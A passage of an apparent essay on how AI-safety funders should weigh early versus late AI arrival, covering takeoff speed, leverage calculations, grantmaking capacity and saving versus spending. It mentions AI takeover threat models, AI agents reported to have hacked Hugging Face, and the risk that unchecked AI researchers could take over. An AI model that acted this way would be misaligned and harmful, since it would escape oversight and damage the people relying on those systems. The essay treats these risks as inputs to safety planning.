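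A fast takeoff is dangerous because a small lead can become overwhelming. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published in Planned Obsolescence, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra considers a case where a six-month lead in AI means a lead of centuries in weapons. One country could then impose its will on all others, and a misaligned AI system could do the same to humanity. In Cotra's slower version, which she also expects to start later, AI must first automate the physical work behind its own production, so people see changes in the physical world before AI can do all of a scientist's thinking. But she suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect it soon and think takeoff will be very slow, so for them an early date carries little extra danger.

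Early arrival also leaves less time to prepare. However, a 2020 LessWrong forum discussion, *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, suggests that safety could also be neglected if AI arrives very late. If AI progress stalled for years, people might stop thinking about the problem and dismiss those who had warned about it. Risk could then be lowest if AI arrived at some middle date.

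Early arrival may be safer because of the methods used to build AI. Forethought thinks systems trained on human writing may be unusually easy to align, and *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) gives similar reasons for putting the chance of catastrophe lower than its author did five years ago. But the author also guesses that only 10–20% of alignment work is done, and doesn't expect the rest to be finished in time. Early arrival could therefore mean a safer method but less complete research.

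Opinion on machine-learning methods has changed a good deal since the 2020 discussion, which treated the methods of the day as hard to make safe. It counted their likely use in early scenarios as a weak reason to think later arrival more tractable. Even if AI arrives early, today's methods might not stay in use for long. Kokotajlo expects new approaches to appear soon after AI greatly accelerates research. The systems that first automate AI research could then be trained on human text but build a superintelligence that is not, which would remove much of the protection that such training provides.

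### Evidence that date, takeoff and risk go together

The AI Futures Project has built a simulation that estimates arrival date and takeoff speed together. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes many runs with different guesses for uncertain inputs, such as how quickly AI gets better at choosing research directions. A run counts here as "very fast" if each doubling of AI's boost to research would take less than about 70% as long as the one before, even if only AI's research judgement improved. Using Lifland's inputs, 17% of all runs are very fast, compared with 35% of runs in which AI surpasses the best human programmers in 2027.

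Very fast takeoffs are about twice as common in the early runs, but they are still a minority there. The difference arises partly because the group built its model on the assumption that AI's coding ability and research judgement tend to improve quickly or slowly together, so runs in which coding is automated early also tend to have faster takeoffs.

Kokotajlo, who worked on the model, isn't sure that the correlation is right. If AI takes longer to arrive, companies will have far more computing power by then. The first methods to work might also use that power inefficiently, so AI could improve suddenly by finding better ones. Late arrival could then lead to an extremely fast takeoff.

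In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added the time developers need to train a new model before they can benefit from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead also gave each run a 25% chance of having a six-month minimum takeoff length, to allow for delays that the model leaves out. The 17% and 35% are therefore probably too high by the group's current standards, though the gap between them may not have narrowed.

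Almost no forecasts of catastrophe are broken down by arrival date. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, has a single forecast covering all arrival dates. In October 2025 it was 2%, from 142 participants. If AI has a one-in-five chance of arriving early, a total risk of 2% means the risk given early arrival is at most 10%, and it is that high only if late arrival is completely safe. However, the forecast may be too low, because nobody can collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction.

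In 2025, Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave a 45% chance of "doom" if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2040. Testing whether earlier arrival means higher risk would require a matching estimate for arrival after 2040. The gap between 45% and 2% is probably due more to the wording and the people answering than to the dates, because "doom" can include outcomes much less extreme than extinction. For now, the case that early arrival is riskier rests on the arguments about takeoff and preparation, with some support from a model that uses the same assumptions.

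### When more danger makes money more effective

Even if early arrival is riskier, a dollar spent on it does more good only if the chance of success is easier to change in that scenario. A common way to represent this is an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat when success is almost impossible, steepest when it is as likely as not, and nearly flat again when it is almost certain.

Let P be the chance of success, and let x be a score for how favourable the situation is. The logistic curve, the usual choice of S-curve, is:

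P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

The score x is the logarithm of the odds of success, P ÷ (1 − P). The slope of the curve, which is the gain in P per unit of x for a small increase in x, is P × (1 − P). The table gives this slope at five starting points, along with the gain in P from a project that improves the odds by 10%.

| Chance of success | Slope, P(1 − P) | Gain from 10% better odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.5 percentage points |
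| 20% | 0.16 | 1.6 percentage points |
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.4 percentage points |
| 80% | 0.16 | 1.5 percentage points |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.8 percentage points |

As the chance of a good outcome falls from 90% to 50%, leverage rises. Below 50%, leverage falls as the danger grows, because so many other things are likely to go wrong that solving one problem rarely changes the outcome.

Suppose that the chance of success is 50% if AI arrives early and 90% if it arrives late. A dollar that improves the odds by the same proportion in both cases has about 2.8 times as much leverage in the early scenario ((0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.1)). A pessimist who puts the chances at 5% and 50% would agree that early arrival is more dangerous, but should conclude that a dollar has about 5.3 times as much leverage in the late scenario. In general, a dollar has more leverage in the more dangerous scenario only if the two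 chances of success add up to more than 100%.

This S-curve doesn't suit every grant. A safeguard that would prevent one takeover in ten at either date, whatever else people do, has a benefit proportional to the risk, 1 − P, so its benefit keeps rising as the chance of success falls. If that chance is 5% for early arrival and 50% for late, the safeguard does 1.9 times as much good in the early scenario. The S-curve multiplies the risk by P, which suits work that helps only if many other things also go right. Much alignment research is like this, since a good method achieves little if no company adopts it or if someone steals the model. A pessimistic funder who still favours early arrival therefore has reason to look for safeguards that work even if little else goes right.

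Leverage also depends on more than the slope, because a dollar may change the odds by different amounts at different dates. If the score x rises with the logarithm of total spending r, the leverage of a dollar is proportional to P × (1 − P) ÷ r. Suppose success has a 10% chance in the early scenario and a 50% chance in the late one. Based on the slope alone, early arrival has 0.36 times the leverage of late arrival. But if the world will have spent only a third as much by the early date, the ratio is 3 × 0.36, or about 1.1, so the two scenarios have nearly equal leverage.

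How much safety money can achieve if AI arrives early depends on why early arrival is dangerous. Each dollar changes the odds of success more if the danger is that few people have worked on the problem, and less if takeoff is so fast that nobody has time to use the research. Two funders who agree that early arrival carries a 60% risk can therefore have good reasons to focus on different arrival dates if they disagree about the cause of that risk.

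A funder's uncertainty also affects the slope. Someone who gives success a 50% chance may think the outcome is finely balanced, which puts the slope at 0.25. Another person may think alignment is either easy, with a 90% chance of success, or hard, with a 10% chance, and consider the two equally likely. The overall chance is still 50%, but the slope is 0.09 in both cases. The average slope equals P × (1 − P) at the average chance of success, minus the variance of that chance across the possibilities. Risk estimates near 50% are therefore weak evidence of high leverage unless the people making them think human effort could decide the outcome.

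### Playing to your outs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), brought the S-curve into this debate with MIRI's 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. The dialogue is about a company that plans to let drones buy and sell goods. Amber, an investor, hopes that some advice could raise the chance of a secure system from 0% to 10%. Coral, a security expert, replies that effort multiplies the odds instead of adding percentage points. If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1, a fivefold improvement only reduces them to 200,000 to 1, and both round to a 0.0% chance. Coral would find it much more worthwhile to help a project with a 15% chance, which the same improvement would raise to about 47%.

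Yudkowsky later applied the idea to humanity's prospects in a post announcing a "death with dignity" strategy. The post was dated April 1, but Yudkowsky had made similar remarks on other days. The post suggests that people who think survival is extremely unlikely should try to improve the log odds of survival, the score x on the curve, and treat each improvement as a little more dignity. Progress is easier to notice on that scale when the probability hardly moves.

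Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, agrees with the goal of Yudkowsky's strategy but finds its name demoralising. The alternative, "play to your outs", comes from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, which Eli Rose brought up in a conversation about Yudkowsky's post. An "out" is a draw that would still let a losing player win. A player who is far behind and tries only to limit the damage will almost always lose, so it is better to work out which draws could still win and play as if one of them will come. Ladish thinks this describes the same strategy in a more motivating way.

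A pessimistic funder may be able to make more difference if AI arrives late. Suppose AI has a 75% chance of arriving early, when success has a 1% chance, and a 25% chance of arriving late, when success has a 20% chance. If a dollar improves the odds of success by the same proportion at both dates, it raises the chance of success, p, by an amount proportional to p(1 − p). Multiplying this by the probability of each scenario gives about 0.007 for early arrival and 0.04 for late. Late arrival therefore gets about 84% of the weight, although it is only a third as likely.

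An out still has to be likely enough to justify working toward it. If late arrival had only a 2% chance, early arrival would get about two-thirds of the weight, even if the late scenario offered a 50% chance of success. Ladish warns against assuming that one clever but unlikely plan will work, and advises people who see no outs to spend their time looking for some. People can still reasonably work on one necessary part of a plan while other parts remain doubtful. For instance, a funder could pay for alignment research that would need a decade to mature, if AI has a realistic chance of taking that long to arrive.

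A strategy of focusing on scenarios that offer a realistic route to success can favor early arrival. Someone who thinks that training on human text is humanity's best protection, for example, may see the best chance in AI arriving before another method replaces it. The arrival date is therefore only a rough guide to which scenarios offer such a route.

Holden Karnofsky is much less pessimistic. In *Success without dignity*, he sees a real chance of avoiding takeover even if the field hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries. He places humanity in the part of the curve where extra effort is most valuable, so the pessimist's reason to bet on an unlikely scenario no longer applies. But this doesn't settle whether to fund work for early or late arrival. If success has a 40% chance in the early scenario and a 60% chance in the late one, the curve is equally steep at both points, and the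 funder must decide on other grounds.

### How averaging hides the correlation

Leverage estimates change the weights on arrival dates only if they differ by date. If a funder instead multiplies each date's probability by a single estimate averaged over all scenarios, that number cancels out when the weights are normalized, leaving the original probabilities. The error can be large when leverage depends on something correlated with the date, such as takeoff speed.

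In an invented example, AI has a 40% chance of arriving early and a 60% chance of arriving late. Takeoff is fast in 75% of early cases and 25% of late ones. A dollar does 1 unit of good if takeoff is fast and 4 if it is slow, because a slow takeoff leaves time to use what the money has bought.

| | Early arrival | Late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 40% | 60% |
| Leverage at that date | 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.75 | 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 4 = 3.25 |
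| Probability × leverage | 0.70 | 1.95 |
| Correct weight | 26% | 74% |
| Weight using average leverage | 40% | 60% |

Average leverage across both dates is 2.65. Using this average for each date gives early arrival too much weight, because early arrival usually comes with a fast takeoff, where money does less good. If money instead did four times as much good in fast takeoffs as in slow ones, perhaps because fast takeoffs are riskier and success is still likely, the correct weight on early arrival would be about 55%. A funder therefore can't tell which date to favour from the correlation between early arrival and fast takeoff alone.

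The size of the correction depends on how strong the correlation is. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 figures, very fast takeoffs made up 35% of the runs with superhuman coding in 2027 and 17% of all runs. If a dollar again does 1 unit of good in those takeoffs and 4 in all others, leverage for a 2027 arrival is 2.95, about 15% below the average of 3.49. On those figures, takeoff speed would be a fairly small correction unless money were almost useless in the fastest cases or speed had a much greater effect than in this simple two-way split.

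### Knowing who will build the AI

The case for favouring early arrival relies partly on knowing which companies will probably build the AI and having contacts there. If a government takes over AI development, Forethought expects the government's project to be harder to influence than today's companies, even if safety advocates have had years to build political connections.

MacAskill's estimates give a rough idea of how much it matters which country reaches advanced AI first. He puts the chance that the United States gets there before China at 95% if it arrives in 2027, 80% if in 2035 and 50% if in 2045. If a grant is useful only when the United States is first, its expected value is 1.9 times as high for arrival in 2027 as in 2045, and about 1.2 times as high as in 2035, other things being equal. Which country is first matters much less for research that any developer can use, or for a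 safety standard that several governments could adopt.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, had the leading Chinese developer about six months behind the best American models by mid-2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead judge that to be basically right, although one index of AI capability put the gap at about four months. The scenario also had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and making computing power a high priority by then, but they see no sign that this has happened. In this one case, the gap between the leading developers was easier to predict than what a government would do, even a year ahead.

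### Political tractability

Election dates matter for government policy. The Trump administration, which as of late 2026 opposes strict AI regulation but accepts some safeguards, is due to stay in office until January 2029. If AI arrives before then, binding federal rules will need the administration's consent or enough votes in Congress to override a veto. A funder who thinks both are unlikely has a reason to prepare for later arrival, when another president might be more willing to act, though the next president could also be less willing.

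Suppose a campaign for a safety law has a 2% chance of succeeding under the current administration and would have a 6% chance under the next. A law passed now would help whenever AI arrives, but a law passed under the next administration would come too late if AI arrives before 2029. If early arrival has a 40% chance, preparing for the next administration gives a 3.6% chance (60% × 6%) of a useful law, compared with 2% for campaigning now. The two options tie when the chance of early arrival is two-thirds. Greenblatt's estimate of just under 30% by the end of 2028 is well below that, but someone confident that AI will arrive in 2027 would do better to campaign now, despite the poor odds.

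Some preparation is useful under either administration. The AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August 2026, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. In November the project proposed controlling the pace of leading AI development by reallocating computing power. A detailed proposal costs much less than a campaign, and officials could adopt it quickly if an accident changed their minds. Technical work inside AI companies also depends less on who is president. A difficult political climate before 2029 therefore lowers the leverage of some grants aimed at early arrival much more than others.

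Successful policy could also change the arrival date. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would move some probability from early arrival to late. The weighting formula leaves this out because it holds the probabilities fixed. If the chance of success is 50% in the early scenario and 80% in the late one, moving one percentage point of probability from early to late could raise the overall chance of success by as much as 0.3 points.

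Deliberately delaying AI would probably reduce risk by less than the difference between early and late scenarios, because the safety of late arrival depends partly on why AI arrives late. If it arrives late because each improvement is difficult, it will tend to have a slow takeoff. If governments held it back, it might still improve very quickly once the restrictions end, especially if companies keep adding computing power during the delay. A funder who pays for work on a slowdown should therefore ask whether the policy would also limit the growth in computing power, and what safety researchers would do with the extra time.

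## How much money can be put to good use before an early arrival

Forethought's advice that funders look towards 2035 depends on the claim that if AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, AI safety will be short of skilled people rather than money. That shortage would limit the field's absorptive capacity, the amount it can spend in a given time before extra spending achieves much less. The best available test of this claim is the experience of Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder of AI safety, which has spent 2026 trying to give money away faster.

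### A year of faster and larger grants

Coefficient Giving roughly doubled its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025, from $168 million to $351 million. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, an August 2026 career guide, puts Coefficient's 2025 total above $400 million, probably because it counts more kinds of AI grant. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed another $352 million. It expects about $1 billion of this year's AI grants to come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, with more from other donors it advises.

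To move this much, Coefficient cut steps from its approval process. A typical grant now needs active agreement from only one person besides the lead investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Grants have also grown, and Coefficient made most of its grants above $20 million against global catastrophic risks in 2026. The largest for AI safety, at $160 million, went to Resolution, an alignment research group led by Geoffrey Irving. Pirate Wires (2026) dates the group to June, and Resolution reports that the grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

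These figures are commitments, and the work they fund comes later. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will receive $68 million over three years, and Redwood Research's $70 million covers two years. If recipients spend half of each commitment in the year of the grant and half in the next, their spending would be about $260 million in 2025 and $675 million in 2026. Even with fast approval, a grant from Coefficient in late 2027 would fund little work before a deadline that December.

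### Which people are scarce

One possible shortage is of people who choose grants. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, quickly and tentatively estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff do this work worldwide. If they direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for $17–33 million. Hazell had just left Coefficient, which regularly rejected proposals that looked good enough, or left them waiting a long time, because nobody had time to assess them. Coefficient also paused an open call for AI governance proposals, partly so staff could seek out new projects themselves. 80,000 Hours heard similar complaints from other large funders, and warns that much of the new money might take years to reach projects.

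All of these accounts come from people trying to recruit grantmakers, and Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours. When Coefficient advertised for grantmakers this spring, one sceptical reader named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that another fund moves millions with temporary staff who investigate for a month or two. Coefficient replied that some good organisations may lack money because they want to rely less on a single funder, and others because they could use more only on projects below Coefficient's standard. A shortage of grantmakers explains only the other cases it gave, in which nobody has had time to look again at an organisation that has grown since its last grant, or to take a first look at another's plans for expansion.

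Larger grants also let a small number of grantmakers distribute more money. A grantmaker who can investigate 20 proposals a year moves $20 million if the average grant is $1 million, and $100 million if it is $5 million. A shortage of grantmakers therefore need not limit total funding, but it does limit how many small and unfamiliar projects get funded, and some of those grow into organisations that can take large grants later.

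More grantmakers would not automatically find more good projects, either. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants when Coefficient Giving was still called Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of staff had held back its spending. But when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. Grantmakers now try to create such projects by recruiting founders, which takes far more of their time per dollar than answering applications. Coefficient's *Project Tailwind* (2026) is a public call for people willing to start such projects.

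There may also be too few people who can do the work, and the terms of the Resolution grant suggest that Coefficient takes this possibility seriously. Resolution is guaranteed $108 million. The other $52 million, almost a third of the grant, depends on how well its hiring goes and how much computing power it needs.

Higher pay can ease this shortage, but the cost per additional researcher rises as more are hired. Suppose an organisation employs 50 researchers at $300,000 each and must offer $500,000 to attract ten more. If it pays everyone equally, raises for existing staff cost $10 million and the new salaries cost $5 million, so each additional researcher costs $1.5 million. If five of the ten come from other safety teams, the cost per researcher added to the field is $3 million. Resolution pays much more than nonprofits and universities do, but can't match the shares that leading AI companies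 offer.

So the supply of people limits what money can do by 2028, but that limit is not fixed at last year's spending. Commitments grew sixfold in two years, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the field could absorb no more. That growth is still weak evidence about whether the field could absorb tens of billions, and it measures only how much money moved. Most of the work funded by the 2026 grants is unfinished, so nobody knows yet whether it is as good as the work that cheaper grants funded in 2024.

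### How neglected the field is now

The number of people working full-time on AI safety grew roughly 40% a year, from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. About 600 of the 1,100 do technical research. Research output may be growing faster, since major machine-learning conferences accepted over a hundred times as many safety papers in 2026 as in 2019.

Safety funding has grown faster than staff. Eleven funders' totals add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, although several are rough estimates and some grants are counted twice. If staff numbers grew by another 40% this year, funding per worker has more than doubled, from about $500,000 to $1.2 million. The amount per worker means little, because AI companies and governments pay many of these workers, but the increase is what one would expect if staff were becoming scarcer relative to money.

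Neglectedness depends on total funding by the deadline. 80,000 Hours guesses that philanthropists had given AI safety less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026. The table starts from $5 billion, takes $1.8 billion as this year's rate, and projects the total under different rates of growth. The last column divides the later total by the earlier one, following Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule.

| Annual growth in giving after 2026 | Total by end of 2027 | Total by end of 2030 | Value of a dollar for 2027 relative to 2030 |
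|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7.7 billion | $13.1 billion | 1.7 |
| 50% | $8.6 billion | $27.8 billion | 3.2 |
| 100% | $9.5 billion | $59.9 billion | 6.3 |

The first row is probably too cautious, since Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation still have large sums to give. The last row would require almost $29 billion in donations in 2030 alone, far more than the field could use well without some new way to spend it.

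The ratios also assume that a dollar produces as much finished work by the end of 2027 as by 2030. If only 30% of the work that a dollar buys today is finished by the end of 2027, and all of it by 2030, the ratios fall to about 0.5, 1.0 and 1.9. Someone who expects giving to level off should then prefer the later deadline, while someone who expects it to double every year should still prefer the earlier one. The ratios do not fall for a grant that produces work immediately, such as one that buys computing power for an existing team.

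### What money buys within a year

The fastest way to spend money is to give more resources to people who already know what they are doing. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026) offered up to $50,000 per project in credits on its model-training service for studying the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Researchers can use such credits immediately, but even a thousand maximum awards would total only $50 million.

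Existing teams can take larger sums. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. The following July, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside investigators. Redwood could respond within weeks because it had already done years of relevant research. A funder who had waited for the hack before looking for investigators would have had to hire them away from another organization.

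Money can also buy public communication quickly. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that a Silicon Valley group close to the safety movement is paying for coverage of AI. Articles can appear within months, though public opinion or law may take much longer to change.

Donors could spend far more on politics. Manifund expected spending on the 2026 US elections to reach $20 billion, and more in 2028. An extra $100 million would be 0.5% of the 2026 figure, so elections as a whole are not neglected, though a donor could pick races where AI policy is an issue. But most election money given now will affect who governs only after a 2027 or 2028 arrival, because the Congress elected last month will sit until January 2029. Campaigns over particular bills can work faster. 80,000 Hours credits philanthropic money with supporting the effort that stopped a moratorium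 on state AI laws.

### What takes three to ten years

New organisations and trained researchers usually take several years to have much effect. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, received its first $250,000 from Coefficient in 2019, when it was a student side project. It ran its first cohort with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. According to Hazell, it now trains around 100 people at a time in several cohorts a year, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. A similar programme started today might reach that scale around 2033. Coefficient chose MATS as an example because it succeeded, so a typical small grant will have produced much less.

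Resolution may shorten this schedule, because it started with an experienced leader and enough money to hire a full team. Coefficient gives a related argument for funding organisations before they strictly need the money, since hiring and planning take time. It therefore values a dollar today above a dollar in two years.

Over a decade, money can build research fields and government expertise. When governments set up AI safety institutes, many of the people they hired had learned the subject in nonprofit jobs and fellowships. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that these institutes have had trouble keeping staff and that philanthropy can train people whom regulators may later hire.

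Work outside the United States and China receives much smaller sums. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, for work on how other countries can make AI safer. They might, for example, host independent evaluators or help verify agreements between the two powers. Some of these projects could produce a policy paper in months, but a trusted verification body would take years to build. A funder who begins in 2033 could not have one ready by 2035 simply by paying more.

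### Buying AI research labour

In their Forethought conversation about saving for the intelligence explosion, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson suggest getting around the hiring limit by waiting until AI systems can do the research. Donors could then direct AI researchers to biological defence, information security and interpretability (the study of how AI models arrive at their outputs). MacAskill and Davidson also mention neglected subjects that need little besides thought, such as population ethics. They expect a period of philanthropic bargains for donors who adapt faster than large institutions.

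A slower takeoff makes this labour more valuable even if its price is the same. Suppose running an AI researcher for a year costs $100,000, so that $1 billion buys 10,000 years of work. If takeoff lasts three months, the donor must run 40,000 copies at once to use the money in time. If it lasts two years, 5,000 are enough. Suppose also that each round of research takes two weeks because some experiments can't go any faster. The short takeoff allows about six rounds and the long one 52. Extra copies can try more ideas in each round, but they still have to wait for the results of one round before they can use them in the next.

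MacAskill worries that learning to run philanthropy well at a large scale may require a sequence of real-world experiments, which more AI thinking can't shorten. Manifund similarly argues that donors learn by giving money and evaluating the results. A donor who has never spent more than $10 million a year would be badly placed to spend $1 billion in three months, even if they could hire AI researchers that work around the clock.

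The price could also rise steeply during a takeoff, because AI companies will want the same chips to improve their own systems and serve customers. If the cost of an AI researcher rose tenfold, $1 billion would buy only 1,000 years of work. A company might also keep its best system for internal use, and then donors could not buy that labour at any price.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this competition for computing power. In the model, an AI company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, while a regulator limits how much service customers can lose and how long progress can be delayed. If the extra computing power for safety research comes from customers, and the company does more of the safety work early in the takeoff, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% in a dangerous case and from 25%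 to 14% in a milder one. Rules that also cut capability research lower the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

The result is encouraging because a donor who buys AI labour on the open market would also take computing power from other customers. But the company in Gan's model commits its computing power in advance, whereas a donor has to find a willing seller. The fall in risk also depends on the assumption that safety research at this scale works.

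AI companies may do some of this work themselves. Leading companies plan to redirect AI labour to safety once AI starts to automate research, a period that Ajeya Cotra calls "crunch time". According to the notes to Cotra's interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in October 2025, no company had committed to a particular share of that labour, and competition might make the plan impossible. Philanthropic purchases would matter most in that case, but intense competition would also make computing power most expensive.

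Even cheap and plentiful AI labour is of little use if nobody can trust the results. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that checking all the work slows research down, while not checking it gives AI systems the power to take over. If 1,000 human experts can each check the output of ten AI researchers, only 10,000 AI researchers are useful, even if the donor can afford a million, so research is again limited by a shortage of people, this time reviewers. Manifund objects that handing AI systems hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment would itself look like letting them take over.

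Resolution plans to spend heavily on AI systems for theoretical research, partly because there are more ways to check whether a theoretical answer is correct. If its researchers can use these systems to produce results that other experts accept, donors will have evidence for the strategy before a takeoff begins. Failure in the next two years would be weaker evidence against it, because later systems will be more capable.

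The prospect of cheap AI labour also affects what is worth buying now. Cotra advises, in Wiblin's summary, using the period before crunch time for work that inherently takes a long time. A donor who expects AI to do routine research cheaply in 2029 has less reason to pay for such research today, but more reason to pay for trained reviewers, secure computing facilities and agreements with AI companies about access.

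### Signs that the next dollar is worth less

If returns are logarithmic, spending six times as much each year should reduce what the next dollar achieves to about a sixth, unless new people and ideas arrive in the meantime. One informal estimate is that the opportunities still open in AI safety are already several times worse than the average grant, and that doubling annual spending from $1 billion would roughly halve the value of the next dollar, which is consistent with logarithmic returns.

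A fall in returns should show up in a funder's stated standard. According to 80,000 Hours, Coefficient aims for each dollar to help people over 2,000 times as much as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If Coefficient lowered this bar for AI safety while its spending rose, that would be good evidence of diminishing returns. It has announced no such change, and says it still turns down good proposals. But safety grants rely mainly on judgement, so the standard applied in practice could fall without anyone changing the number. The bar could also have held because Coefficient was underspending before, when it had too few staff to fund everything that met it.

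Coefficient's spending outside AI safety is also informative. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announces that Coefficient will commit this sum to GiveWell's mostly health-related programmes. If Coefficient could turn unlimited money into excellent safety work, it would have a strong reason to move some of this money to AI safety. It may have other reasons not to, including its donors' commitment to several causes, so the grant is only weak evidence that good uses of money in AI safety run out.

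Unfunded projects are harder to interpret. Forethought reported a funding gap even though Coefficient and another large donor adviser, Longview Philanthropy, had endorsed its work. It said the work was unusual and its private donors could not easily fill the gap. A gap like that suggests the next dollar is still valuable, whereas a long list of rejected proposals suggests the opposite if funders had time to read them and found them weak. Funders could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how many proposals they rejected on merit, how many they never investigated, and how much money each group requested.

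The Resolution grant is a more specific test. If the organisation hires quickly and receives the conditional $52 million, large sums can still buy additional research capacity. If Coefficient keeps the money, or most of it goes on higher pay for people who already worked on safety, then the amount each dollar can achieve before an early arrival is falling faster than the growth in grants suggests.

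## Whether saved money grows faster than opportunities are lost

A donor who runs out of good grants this year can invest what is left and give it later. By then the donor will probably have more money, but AI may already have arrived, and the best opportunities may be gone. The decision to wait depends on whether the money grows faster than the opportunities disappear.

### The break-even calculation

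Suppose a donor waits T years while the money grows at a rate g each year. Let q be the chance that AI arrives during the wait. Let v be the good a dollar does after the wait, if AI has not arrived, as a multiple of the good a dollar does today. If money still unspent when AI arrives does no good, waiting pays only when:

(1 + g)^T × (1 − q) × v > 1

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, assumed that money committed to effective altruism was growing at 20% a year. They expected this rate to fall towards 8.5%, the historical return on shares in large American companies. Ord's forecast gives a 20% chance that AI arrives within five years, and Greenblatt's gives 50%. The table shows growth over five years multiplied by the chance that AI has not arrived by then, and the smallest v at which waiting is worthwhile.

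| Annual growth | Money after five years | Result with a 20% chance of arrival | Result with a 50% chance of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | × 1.50 | 1.20 (v must exceed 0.83) | 0.75 (v must exceed 1.33) |
| 20% | × 2.49 | 1.99 (v must exceed 0.50) | 1.24 (v must exceed 0.80) |

On Ord's forecast, a donor who earns 8.5% should wait if a dollar spent in five years does at least 83% as much good as a dollar spent today. On Greenblatt's forecast, the later dollar would have to do at least 33% more good than a dollar spent today, so the donor should wait only if much better projects are likely to appear.

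Extra leverage in early scenarios lowers v, because only a dollar given today can help in them. Suppose a dollar given today does three times as much good if AI arrives within five years as it does if AI arrives later, and that in the later case a dollar given in five years does as much good as one given today. Then v is 1 ÷ (3q + 1 − q), which is 0.71 on Ord's forecast and 0.5 on Greenblatt's. With these values, waiting does more good than giving today in only one of the four cases, 20% growth with Ord's forecast.

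The chance to learn while waiting raises v. In 2025, people who wanted to reduce AI risk were debating whether to hold or sell shares in AI companies, and one participant illustrated this with invented figures. A dollar for a favourite project today might be worth the same as $1.70 committed to that project next year. But the donor may change their mind by then, so $1.40 that they could spend on anything might be just as good. The money would then have to grow by only 40% over the year to justify waiting, instead of 70%. The participant had regretted putting savings into a donor-advised fund, which can pay only registered charities, after coming to think that the best opportunities were elsewhere. Others replied that donors learn mainly by funding projects and seeing what happens, which is a reason to start now.

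### A model with one funder and two stocks

The break-even rule compares giving everything now with giving everything later. Cook and Corlouer's model instead looks for the best amount to spend every year. It imagines a single funder who controls all the community's money for AI risk and can spend it on research or influence. Research includes technical knowledge and trained researchers. Influence is control over how companies develop AI, whether through personal contacts or through laws. With the default inputs, the two stocks and the money change as follows:

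- change in money = investment growth − spending on research − spending on influence
- change in research = (research spending)^0.3 − 3% of existing research
- change in influence = (influence spending)^0.2 × (existing influence)^0.3 × price factor − 25% of existing influence

Because of the exponents on spending, doubling a year's research budget produces only 23% more new research, and doubling the influence budget produces only 15% more new influence. The funder therefore gains by spreading money over many years. The price factor falls as more groups compete for influence.

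Research and influence together determine how prepared the community is, and the chance of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness. The model weights each year's chance of success by the probability that AI arrives that year, and applies a 2% annual discount for other catastrophes. It then searches for the spending schedule with the highest total.

The best schedule depends on the median arrival date and on how hard success is. In the easy, medium and hard cases, success would have had a 25%, 10% or 4% chance if AI had arrived in 2022. These are the average shares of capital that the model spends each year between 2022 and 2030:

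| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Greater difficulty raises the best spending rate when AI is close and lowers it when AI is distant. A funder who expects AI to arrive late can save until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the S-curve, but one who expects it by 2030 has to start spending at once. Cook and Corlouer put the community's actual spending rate at no more than 3%. Compared with spending a constant 4%, the best schedule improves the model's score by less than 2% in the hard case with a median arrival date of 2050, and by 39% in the medium case with a median of 2030.

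The high rates depend on confidence about the inputs. In a later version of the model, which treated nearly all the inputs as uncertain, the best constant rate was 4–6% a year. If the funder could change the rate once, in 2030, the best plan was about 8% before then and 6% afterwards. This version used few random samples, so its numbers are rough.

### When the model favours a wager

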